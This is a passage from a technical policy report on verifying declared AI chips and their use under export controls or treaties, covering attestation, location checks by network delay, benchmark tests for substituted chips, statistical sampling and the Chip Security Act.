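Stored servers need extra preparation because a warehouse may not have the 10 kW supply and cooling needed to run one. Inspectors could bring servers one by one to a test bench. Suppose a warehouse holds 2,000 servers and a diverter has replaced 407 of them with dummies. Under the IAEA formula, inspectors need to sample only 12 servers for a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one dummy. Even at an hour per server, they could finish in one and a half working days.

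### Asking a chip to sign a message

Attestation avoids much of this manual work. The chip contains a private key, a secret number that it uses to produce digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature without learning the private key. The check has four steps:

1. The inspector's computer generates a new random number, the challenge.
2. The server passes the challenge to the accelerator.
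3. The accelerator signs the challenge, usually together with a report on its internal software, and returns the signature with a certificate from the manufacturer.
4. The inspector's computer checks that the certificate is genuine, the signature matches the public key and the random number is the one it sent.

The operator cannot replay an old answer because it would contain the wrong number. A valid answer proves that a device with that private key was switched on and connected when it received the challenge. It doesn't prove that the device was in the server in front of the inspector, unless the inspector has disconnected the network.

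Because thousands of chips can sign at once, inspectors could challenge all 100,000 in the hall instead of a sample of 71. Detection would then no longer depend on a significant quantity being spread over many chips. Inspectors would still have to check some chips by hand, because a chip that is broken, in storage or too old to have a suitable key cannot sign.

The certificate is as important as the signature. If inspectors accepted any key the operator registered on the first day, the operator could put a cheap signing device in a dummy and pass every later check. The inspectors need a production record from the manufacturer that links each key to one serial number and one model. With that record, they could also detect a working chip that someone had borrowed and relabelled, because its key would belong to a different entry.

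The manufacturer could protect its customers' privacy by answering yes or no for each key, without releasing the whole record. Mobile networks already make a similar comparison, as IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes: they check a phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones before letting it connect. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation.)

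A manufacturer's record is much weaker evidence if the state under inspection controls the manufacturer. The manufacturer could issue certificates for chips that do not exist or put the same key in two chips. Inspectors would then need to watch production or register each chip themselves.

Researchers have reported weaknesses in attestation hardware from several manufacturers. Intel and AMD, whose processors take part in attestation in many AI servers, have replied that these features are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. That answer may satisfy a cloud customer who trusts the building's owner, but an inspector has more reason to worry because the owner is the party under inspection and has physical access every day.

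### Tying an identity to the silicon

If somebody copies a chip's private key, another device can give valid answers as if it were that chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a suitable program can measure the differences.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* reports a small test in which each GPU ran the fingerprinting program ten times for each setting. Eight runs went into a register and the other two served as later checks. The closest fingerprint in the register belonged to the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two checks raised this to 100 per cent.

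The single-run accuracy would be too low for an inspection. If each honest chip had a 1.2 per cent chance of failing to match, a sample of 71 would produce at least one false mismatch 58 per cent of the time. Two runs may solve that problem, but the test was small, and a larger register would contain more chips with similar fingerprints. Inspectors could make confusion between similar chips less likely by comparing each chip only with the fingerprint registered for its serial number, not the whole list. The accuracy figures are for genuine chips, so they do not measure how often a deliberate imitation would succeed.

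*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes adding a secure processor beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Inspectors would have to verify each accelerator before installing the enclosure, or they might enclose a dummy.

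### Preventing an operator from showing one chip twice

An operator who learns in advance which chips will be checked can hide missing ones by filling only the selected empty slots. If 3,251 of the hall's 100,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 71 will include about two of them on average. With a day's notice, the operator could take two working chips from elsewhere in the hall, relabel them and put them in those slots.

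Inspectors can prevent this by naming each item only when they are ready to test it. They also have to watch the slots they have not yet chosen. Otherwise, the operator could move chips from racks the inspectors have already checked to racks they are about to visit.

An operator with two sites can also have the same servers counted twice. If inspectors visit one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, the operator can move the servers between them by lorry. The IAEA inspects several nuclear sites simultaneously to detect such borrowing. Doing this at ten data centres would require ten teams, but inspectors could send attestation challenges to all ten at once. Since each genuine chip has its own key, one chip could not pass as two. If two sites returned answers with the same key, inspectors would know that somebody had copied the key or that one site was forwarding its challenges to the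 other.

Tags and seals help where chips cannot sign. A tag is an identifier that is hard to copy or transfer. Sandia National Laboratories developed one for arms control, made of clear resin and reflective flakes. Inspectors can photograph the flakes' random pattern and compare it later. A seal shows whether someone has opened a case or removed a server. After testing a server, an inspector can tag it and seal its cover, then check the seal on the next visit instead of repeating the test.

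Repairs make seals difficult to use in a working hall. At the supercomputing centre's yearly replacement rate of 0.45 per cent, technicians would break about nine seals a week among 100,000 chips. At Meta's yearly fault rate of 9 per cent, they could break about 25 a day. An inspector would have to witness each repair or test the server again. Seals are better suited to spare servers, which technicians rarely need to open.

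### Measuring how far away a chip is

A chip can sign a challenge from anywhere with a network connection. To narrow down the chip's location, the inspector measures how long its answer takes to reach a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place. As Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer rules out a distant chip.

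The chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a data centre is near Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, roughly 300 km away. If the signed answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so the chip could not be in either place.

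A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. If the total response time is 100 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 15,000 km away, so inspectors need a fast signing process and landmarks near the declared site.

IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods between about 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and network. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a system designed to tolerate false reports from participants, and states that it located devices to within 100 km across a large part of the area it covered. Such precision can be enough to identify a country, but it cannot show which of two neighbouring buildings contains a chip.

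GPS is more precise, sometimes to within a few metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Someone can also imitate them with equipment costing about $200, according to IAPS. Delay is harder to falsify because an operator can slow an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. A private, unusually direct fibre link could still mislead a system that estimates distance from normal internet delays, but not one that uses the speed of light to calculate the maximum possible distance. Copying the private key would defeat both kinds of system, because a device at the declared site could then answer for a chip elsewhere.

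*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay checks also provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where the Super Micro dummies allegedly stood. A sensible rule would require a physical check of any chip that did not respond within a set period after delivery.

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have already tested the method on H100s. A demonstration on hardware whose operator cooperates does not measure how well the method would resist manipulation by a skilled operator, and IAPS accepts that moderately advanced opponents could still manipulate it.

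### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

US lawmakers have spent more than a year on a bill that could make such checks compulsory for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it as requiring exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown.

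A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee website had already defined a chip security mechanism broadly. The mechanism could be a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, a certification by a US company that kept control of the chips, or a location check based on network delay. These options differ greatly in what they would detect, and even an audit could mean reading labels or switching servers on.

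Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random or short-notice ones, which gives an operator time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about timing is sound. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the basic mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The text allows but does not require the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Such a record would make it much easier to find one chip declared at two sites.

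On 3 December 2026 the bill cleared its last committee obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence package. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final text was not public. Commerce's interim rule of 16 November concerns Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, so it addresses who uses a chip rather than where the chip is.

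In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Industry executives also expect tracking rules to discourage export deals, and trade groups say Chinese competitors would gain, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could introduce security flaws. It compares the checks with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption project in which a researcher found a serious flaw.

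Supporters reply that the bill leaves companies free to choose a method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch, and the group notes that data centres without an internet connection could still be audited on site. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that delay-based checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

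The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software is firmer evidence, because it monitors accelerators and can estimate their location from network delay and other data.

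Customers could decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software when the company first released it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use it. These firms could then show the identity and location of their chips during US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to comply.

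The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips counted worldwide. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the software works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but provides cryptographic attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100, an auditor using this software would have to rely on data from a program running on the operator's own server. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or how auditors will verify locations.

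## Measuring chips to find substituted models and misstated performance

An inspector can find A100s declared as H100s without relying on labels or cryptographic keys by running benchmarks, which are fixed tasks timed on each chip. A useful set covers arithmetic, memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips.

### How the benchmarks work

The usual test of arithmetic speed is to multiply two large square matrices (tables of numbers), because AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, so a chip that finishes in t seconds performs about 2n³/t operations per second. For n = 16,384, that is 8.8 × 10^12 operations. At their peak 16-bit rates, an H100 would finish in about 9 milliseconds and an A100 in about 28.

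The inspector also has to check that the chip did the work. Repeating the multiplication on a trusted machine would be slow, so the inspector can use a shortcut that the mathematician Rusins Freivalds published in the 1970s. If the chip returns C as the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random column of numbers x and checks that A(Bx) equals Cx, apart from rounding. For n = 16,384, this takes about one five-thousandth of the work of the full multiplication.

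One multiplication is too short for a fair test because a chip under heavy load needs time to settle at a speed its power supply and cooling can sustain. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) repeated the same multiplication 100 times per run, after a warm-up. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran each benchmark for at least ten minutes.

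A correctly declared chip will usually fall short of the peak rate on its datasheet. In one test by Ujeniya and colleagues, servers with two ordinary processors and a combined peak of about 5.5 TFLOP/s averaged 3.8 TFLOP/s, because the processors lowered their clock speed under load. An inspector should therefore compare readings from a declared H100 with readings from the same program on H100s known to be genuine, not with the datasheet peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

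To test memory size, the inspector fills the declared memory with random data and reads it back at full speed. A chip with 40 GB cannot do this for a declared 80 GB. To test bandwidth, the inspector has the chip calculate a[i] = b[i] + c[i] × d[i] over long lists of numbers. With 8-byte numbers, each position needs only two operations but moves 32 bytes, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. At peak bandwidth, lists of a billion numbers would take an H100 about 10 milliseconds and an A100 about 16.

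The link test has all the chips in a server send data to one another at once. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed a similar exchange on Nvidia H200s. Large transfers within a server took almost the same time on every attempt, but between servers the slowest transfers took up to ten times as long as the average, possibly because of network congestion. A link test is therefore much easier to interpret within one server than between servers.

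The whole set would take about half an hour per server. Running it on all 12,500 servers in the example hall at the same time would use 50,000 chip-hours, or 0.07 per cent of the hall's chip-hours for the month. Computing centres already test on this scale. Ujeniya and colleagues benchmark their clusters every two weeks, and Sinha and colleagues measured more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in each of five large clusters, one of which had 27,648. Supervision is harder for an inspector, because somebody has to make sure that each server does its own work, and this is easier with a sample of 71 than with a whole hall.

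### Which substitutions each benchmark finds

The next table shows how far the substitute falls short of the declared model on each measurement, using peak figures.

| Declared | Found | Matrix multiplication | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Links in the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | A100, 80 GB | 68 per cent | No gap | 39 per cent | 33 per cent |
| H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | 24 per cent | No gap | About 40 per cent | At least 33 per cent |
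| H100 SXM | H20 | 85 per cent | 20 per cent more | 19 per cent more | No gap |
| H100 SXM | H800 | No gap | No gap | No gap | 56 per cent |
| H200 | H100 SXM | No gap | 43 per cent | 30 per cent | No gap |
| A100, 80 GB | A100, 40 GB | No gap | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | No gap |

No single specification distinguishes every pair of chips. A matrix multiplication test, for example, cannot distinguish an H100 from an H200. Codesota's hardware comparison site, *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), lists both at 989 TFLOP/s. It lists 80 GB of memory for the H100 and 141 GB for the H200, so a memory test can distinguish them.

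Only the link test detects an H800 declared as an H100, and the inspector cannot run it on a chip the operator has removed from its server. The H800's slower links do not rule out large training runs. CUDO Compute's *Why identical GPU clusters diverge in production* notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

These comparisons work only if the declaration names the exact version of each chip. Ujeniya and colleagues tested H100s with 94 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 2.41 TB/s. An inspector who expected the common 80 GB version would measure 28 per cent less bandwidth than expected and might report a genuine H100 as a partial defect.

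### How much identical chips differ

Before calling a slow chip a substitute, the inspector needs to know how slow a genuine one can be. Several studies have run the same work on large numbers of accelerators of one model:

| Study | Accelerators | Work | Spread between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Nvidia V100, three large clusters | 32-bit matrix multiplication | 8 to 9 per cent |
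| Sinha and colleagues | AMD MI60, one cluster of 328 | 32-bit matrix multiplication | 7 per cent |
| Sinha and colleagues | Nvidia RTX 5000, one cluster of 360 | 32-bit matrix multiplication | 5 per cent |
| Sinha and colleagues | Nvidia V100, one cluster of 416 | Training an image-recognition model on four GPUs | 22 per cent |
| Sinha and colleagues | Same cluster | Two programs limited by memory | About 1 per cent |
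| Golden and colleagues | Nvidia V100, A100, H100 and H200, with 2,944 to 6,808 GPUs per test | Matrix multiplication | 1.6 to 14 per cent |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 304 Nvidia A100s and 384 H100s | 64-bit matrix multiplication | Up to 5 per cent |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 160 Nvidia A100s, with similar results on H100s and H200s | Memory bandwidth | Under 0.05 per cent |

The V100 dates from 2017, so the 2022 figures are mainly useful as history, but the newer measurements do not show that the problem has gone away. Golden and colleagues at Meta and Harvard found the 14 per cent spread in Meta's data centres, and attribute the wide range of results to differences in hardware and in where the chips run.

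The two studies measure spread differently. Sinha and colleagues leave out extreme readings and report a range that would cover 99.3 per cent of a bell curve, or 5.4 standard deviations. Ujeniya and colleagues report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which covers 90 per cent of readings, or 3.3 standard deviations on a bell curve. A spread of 8 per cent in Sinha's study and one of 5 per cent in Ujeniya's therefore both correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.5 per cent.

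A 14 per cent spread would mean a standard deviation between 2.6 and 4.3 per cent, depending on which definition fits better. An inspector who knows little about a hall might assume 3 per cent.

### Why genuine chips run at different speeds

Manufacturing differences make some chips leak more electrical current than others, and leakier chips need more power to run at the same clock speed. When an accelerator reaches its power limit, a controller lowers the clock until the power falls, and a leakier chip has to slow down further. Sinha and colleagues observed this in two V100s. Both ran at about 44 °C and close to the 300 W limit, but one settled at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz. The slower chip took about 8 per cent longer to do the same work.

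Memory tests give steadier results because moving data uses less power than multiplying matrices, so the chips stay below their power limit and the controller does not slow them.

Temperature also affects the speed of some chips. Ujeniya and colleagues found that hotter chips were slower among the air-cooled A100s they tested, but temperature had no visible effect on the speed of their water-cooled H100s, which stayed within about 2 °C of 53 °C. Water-cooled chips can still vary in speed. Sinha and colleagues found spreads of 8 and 9 per cent on two water-cooled clusters, about the same as on an air-cooled one.

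A lower power limit makes chips differ more. On 12 V100s, the spread rose from 9 per cent at 300 W to 18 per cent at 150 W. Operators may have good reasons to lower the limit, such as a shortage of electricity, so the inspector has to record the setting before the test and compare the results with those from reference chips at the same setting.

Golden and colleagues recorded the average clock speeds of 286,212 fully utilised H100s in daily service and found values from about 945 to 1,980 MHz. The chips were not running a common benchmark, but the range shows that a genuine H100 can average less than half its maximum clock speed.

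Software settings can slow a whole cluster at once. NVIDIA says its partners' clusters often train models 8 to 12 per cent more slowly than its own reference system, although the hardware is identical. Its engineers traced the gaps to settings in several layers of software, each of which slowed training by a few per cent. These figures come from training on many chips together, so the effect on a single-chip benchmark may be smaller.

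Slow chips tend to stay slow. *PAL* (2024), a method for assigning AI jobs to GPUs, distinguishes fixed causes of slowness, such as manufacturing, from changing ones, such as temperature, and reports that GPUs that perform poorly continue to do so. *GEM* (2026) measured language models on chips from Amazon, AMD and Nvidia. In one group of GPUs, one device remained the slowest and another the fastest regardless of how many requests the chips handled at once.

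An inspector who recorded each chip's speed on a first visit could use that persistence to detect changes on a later one. Ujeniya and colleagues found that repeated readings of a single component varied by less than 1 per cent, far less than readings of different chips, so a change of about 2 per cent would stand out. It could mean a fault, a new setting or a different chip in the slot.

How well the method works depends on the hardware, though. In the older study, the typical variation on one chip was 0.12 and 0.44 per cent on two Nvidia clusters but 6 per cent on the AMD cluster. The method also cannot reveal a substitution that the operator made before the first visit.

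### The smallest gap that one measurement can find

Suppose the inspector raises an alarm when a chip is more than three standard deviations slower than the average genuine chip. A chip whose true gap is exactly three standard deviations will trigger the alarm half the time. The gap has to be about 4.3 standard deviations to trigger it 90 per cent of the time.

| Measurement | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Gap found nine times in ten |
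|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, normal conditions | 1.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| Matrix multiplication, cautious assumption | 3 per cent | 9 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Matrix multiplication, V100s limited to 150 W | 3.3 per cent | 10 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Memory-limited program, 2022 study | 0.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Every substitution in the earlier table produces a gap of at least 24 per cent on some measurement, which is large enough to detect even under the cautious assumption. A single benchmark can therefore detect partial defects as well as gross ones.

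Bias defects in arithmetic are harder to detect. In the example hall, the smallest falsified fraction that could yield 10^25 operations was 3.3 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, one measurement would flag a chip with that gap only about one time in five.

Testing more chips also produces more false alarms. At three standard deviations, a genuine chip triggers the alarm about once in 740 tests, so an honest sample of 71 would produce at least one false alarm 9 per cent of the time. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the inspector would have to raise the threshold to 3.6 standard deviations. On the cautious assumption, that is about 11 per cent, still well below 24 per cent.

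The speeds of real chips do not follow a bell curve exactly, and most outliers are slow. Sinha and colleagues found GPUs that took 1.5 times as long as the typical one. Such a GPU is a third slower than normal, a larger gap than the one between an H100 SXM and an H100 PCIe. An inspector who measured only arithmetic speed could therefore mistake a badly cooled SXM for a PCIe card.

Measuring memory bandwidth as well would probably show whether a slow chip is an overheated SXM or a PCIe card. An overheated SXM should still have most of its bandwidth, whereas a PCIe card would have about 40 per cent less than a normal SXM. The operator could also repair the fault and let the inspector repeat the test. On one of the clusters, which was cooled with mineral oil, the two slowest GPUs were in the same cabinet, and the measurements led administrators to investigate the pump that stirs that cabinet's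 oil.

### Why benchmarks miss understated performance

A benchmark gives a lower bound on what a chip can do. If a chip multiplies matrices at 600 TFLOP/s, it cannot be an A100. An operator who declares an A100 as an H100 cannot make it appear to reach that rate if the inspector controls the program, the clock and the network connection.

Passing off an H100 as an A100 is much easier, because an operator can make a fast chip look slow. A reading of 250 TFLOP/s could come from an A100 at full load or from an H100 that the operator has slowed down. The operator can also hide some of the chip's memory and link capacity. A slow reading doesn't prove deceit either, because genuine chips can run far below their maximum speed.

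The benchmark still has some value against understatement. One reading above the declared model's maximum proves the entry false, so the operator has to slow the chip down for every test. Keeping it slow all the time would bring little benefit, so the operator would have to run it faster between tests to gain from the false entry. This makes testing at short notice valuable.

To find a disguised H100, the inspector needs evidence that does not depend on the chip's performance, which can be deliberately lowered. The most direct evidence is the manufacturer's record of which model it sold under each serial number. The inspector can combine this record with attestation, but an operator who has declared the chip as an older model has an excuse if the chip does not sign a challenge. The inspector would then have to rely on sales documents and the hardware itself.

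A server's power supplies and cooling can suggest which chips it holds. Ujeniya and colleagues list a power limit of 400 W for their A100s and 700 W for their H100s, so eight A100s would need 3.2 kW and eight H100s 5.6 kW. If a server declared to hold eight A100s had power supplies and cooling built for 5.6 kW, that would call for an explanation. It would not prove substitution by itself, because a manufacturer might use one chassis for several models.

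Inspectors could also remove the heat sinks from a few chips and examine the silicon and its markings. Even if this ruined all 49 chips in the sample sized to catch H100s declared as A100s, the operator of a 100,000-chip hall would lose only about one chip in 2,000.

Inspecting the silicon works best for telling chips of different generations apart. According to the cloud company Lyceum, the H200 uses the same die as the H100 but has different memory. The H800 and H20 are also versions of the H100 design. To distinguish these chips, an inspector would also need to examine the memory or ask the manufacturer to interpret the markings.

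### Testing chips one by one or by their average

A gap too small to detect on one chip may show up in the average of many. The IAEA compares the operator's and the inspector's values for each item, and it also calculates the D statistic, to which the term "diversion into D" refers. This is the average difference in the sample multiplied by the number of items in the stratum. If the sampled H100s in the example hall were on average 20 TFLOP/s below their declared performance, the D statistic would be 2 million TFLOP/s, the capacity of about 2,000 H100s.

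How well each test works depends on the kind of measurement error. Burr (2016) and three colleagues, writing in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations*, describe a reading as

reading = true value × (1 + S + R)

- R is random error, which differs from item to item. For chips it would include manufacturing differences and the temperature of each slot.
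- S is systematic error, which all the readings in one inspection share. A hot day or a poor software setting across the hall could cause it.

Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but a shared error doesn't, because it pushes every reading in the same direction. If the random and shared errors have standard deviations r and s, a single reading has a standard deviation of √(r² + s²). Averaging n readings reduces this to √(r²/n + s²), so taking more readings shrinks only the random term.

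Suppose r is 3 per cent, s is 1 per cent, and every H100 in the hall is truly 2 per cent slower than the operator declared. The inspector tests 36 of them.

In the chip-by-chip test, each reading has a standard deviation of 3.16 per cent. The inspector raises an alarm if any chip reads more than three standard deviations, or 9.5 per cent, below its declared rate. An honest hall would set off a false alarm in about 4.7 per cent of inspections. If every chip's true rate is 2 per cent below its declared rate, each has a 0.9 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. The chance that at least one of the 36 does so is about 28 per cent if their errors are independent, or about 25 per cent after allowing for the shared error.

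The average has a standard deviation of √(9/36 + 1), or 1.12 per cent. To keep the false-alarm rate at 4.7 per cent, the inspector sets the threshold at 1.67 standard deviations, or 1.9 per cent. The true gap is slightly larger than the threshold, so the test detects it about 55 per cent of the time.

| Test | Chips | Shared error | Threshold | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip by chip | 36 | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent on any chip | 28 per cent |
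| Average | 36 | 1 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Average | 1,000 | 1 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Average | 36 | 0.5 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 88 per cent |

Testing 1,000 chips instead of 36 raises the chance of detection by only eight percentage points. Testing all 100,000 would leave it at about 63 per cent, because the shared error of 1 per cent would remain. Halving the shared error raises the chance of detection far more, even with the original 36 chips.

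Inspectors could reduce the shared error by bringing a few trusted H100s into the hall and testing them beside the declared ones. Heat or a software setting that slowed both groups equally would then not affect the comparison. Repeated visits can also help if the shared error differs each time. In that case, averaging the results of five visits with 36 chips each would reveal the 2 per cent gap about 99 per cent of the time. But an uncorrected poor setting would affect all five visits. If it slowed every chip by 8 per cent, inspectors relying on the average would almost always accuse an honest operator.

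Testing the average is the wrong way to find a few large gaps. If one of the 36 chips were an A100, it would be 68 per cent short, and the chip-by-chip test would certainly flag it. But that chip would lower the average by only 1.9 per cent, and the test of the average would miss it about half the time.

Burr and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated nuclear inspections that sampled 30 items from a stock of 200. When the operator had falsified 20 items, the item-by-item test and the D statistic each had a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. When the operator spread the falsification over 40 items, the chance fell to 6 per cent for the item-by-item test but only to 14 per cent for the D statistic. All these figures are low because the simulated measurement errors were large.

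An inspector can run both tests on the same readings, which takes no extra machine time. But each test can produce its own false alarms, so the thresholds have to be a little higher to keep the total false-alarm rate at 4.7 per cent.

A 2 per cent gap in speed is a weak sign of diversion, but it could still matter if the declared rate is the measure of how much work the hall can do. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 2 per cent of the hall's output is 6.2 × 10^24 operations, about six times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The same two tests would apply if inspectors measured completed work instead of speed.

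Both tests also assume that the inspector knows r and s. Nuclear inspectors estimate them from earlier measurements, and Burr and colleagues tested how many measurements are needed. Four pairs of readings, two from each of two inspections, were too few. In one example the correct sample size was 22 items, and estimates of it from four pairs were typically off by about 13. Burr and colleagues found that 50 pairs from five inspections gave better estimates, and they consider a study of that size realistic.

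For chips, the important choice would be where to collect the reference readings. Measuring fifty genuine H100s in one hall would show how much chips differ from each other but reveal almost nothing about how much halls differ. Measuring ten in each of five halls would give information about both.

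## Detecting understated use of declared chips

An operator can train a forbidden model on declared H100s, misstate only their use, and still pass every check described so far. The chips are in their slots, their serial numbers match the manufacturer's record, they sign the inspectors' challenges, and they multiply matrices as fast as an H100 should.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with the misuse of declared research reactors. PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes a joint study of these reactors by the United States, France and the United Kingdom. The three governments were worried about past misuse and diversion, which was often discovered only long afterwards. The IAEA also inspected some reactors, such as those below 25 MW of thermal power, less than once a year. According to the IAEA, about 150 safeguarded facilities had research reactors in 2018. The reactors' designs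 vary so widely that inspectors have to adapt their methods to each type.

Inspectors can calculate a reactor's heat output from coolant measurements, and this heat is a good guide to the reactor's use because every fission releases nearly the same amount of energy. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so at 25 MW it would take about 320 days to make 8 kg, one significant quantity. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, but the energy they use per operation varies far more than the energy released per fission.

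### How accurate the declaration must be

At 40 per cent utilisation, the example hall's 100,000 H100s perform about 3.08 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP is 3.25 per cent of that. It would occupy the whole hall for 70 hours, or for 47 minutes a day throughout the period.

The operator can fit in the hidden run in two ways:

- **Addition:** the hall does all its declared work and the hidden run as well, so utilisation is really 41.3 per cent instead of 40.
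- **Substitution:** the hidden run replaces part of the declared work. The hall's total is correct, but 3.25 per cent of the declared work never happened.

Measuring the hall's total computation can reveal only addition. To detect substitution, inspectors have to check what the chips did.

Suppose inspectors using addition want a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run and accept a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The gap must then be about 3.6 standard deviations, so their estimate of the total needs a standard deviation of no more than 0.9 per cent. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the standard deviation could be no more than 0.09 per cent. Errors that affect all chips alike count in full because averaging does not remove them. Baker and colleagues give the example of Meta's training of Llama 3, whose speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with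 the time of day.

The operator's own figure has to be just as precise. If the operator rounds utilisation to the nearest whole per cent, the true value behind an entry of 40 could be anywhere from 39.5 to 40.5, a range equal to 2.5 per cent of the declared work.

### Four measures of one job

"Utilisation" can refer to several quantities. Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" counter gives the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, so it can read 100 per cent while most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Another measure is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that is used. According to Baker and colleagues, this can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software.

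The next table compares two days of honestly declared use of one H100. On both days the chip works on a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Tokens are the word fragments that such models read and write. The power figures (700 and 500 W) and the utilisation figures are illustrative.

| Measure | Training | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time busy | 24 hours (100 per cent) | 24 hours (100 per cent) |
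| Operations performed | 4.6 × 10^19 (53 per cent of peak) | 1.7 × 10^18 (2 per cent) |
| Operations the job required | 3.4 × 10^19 (40 per cent) | 1.7 × 10^18 (2 per cent) |
| Energy | 16.8 kWh | 12 kWh |
| Work completed | 810 million tokens processed | 120 million tokens written |

The training chip performs 27 times as many operations as the other chip but uses only 1.4 times as much energy, and the busy-time counter reads the same for both.

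There are also two honest ways to total the computation used in training, because training software repeats some calculations. "Hardware FLOP utilisation" (53 per cent here) includes the repeats, and "model FLOP utilisation" (40 per cent) leaves them out. The difference between them is ten times the size of the hidden run. For inference, the two totals are normally the same.

Even a correct count of operations does not show whether they produced anything useful. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* includes a training run that discarded every update to the model. The run used electricity as ordinary training does but produced no trained model.

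### Reading the chip's own counters

The proposed checks differ in what they record and in who controls the source:

| Check | What it records | Who controls the source | Tested against deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator telemetry | Counters inside the chip | Operator | Yes, but with honest counters |
| Electricity metering | Power or energy of a chip, server or hall | Inspector | Yes, on A100s and in simulation |
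| Current sensor | Rapid changes in one chip's supply | Inspector | Yes, on single H200s |
| Network records | Data sent between chips | Operator or inspector | Not in the proposals discussed here |
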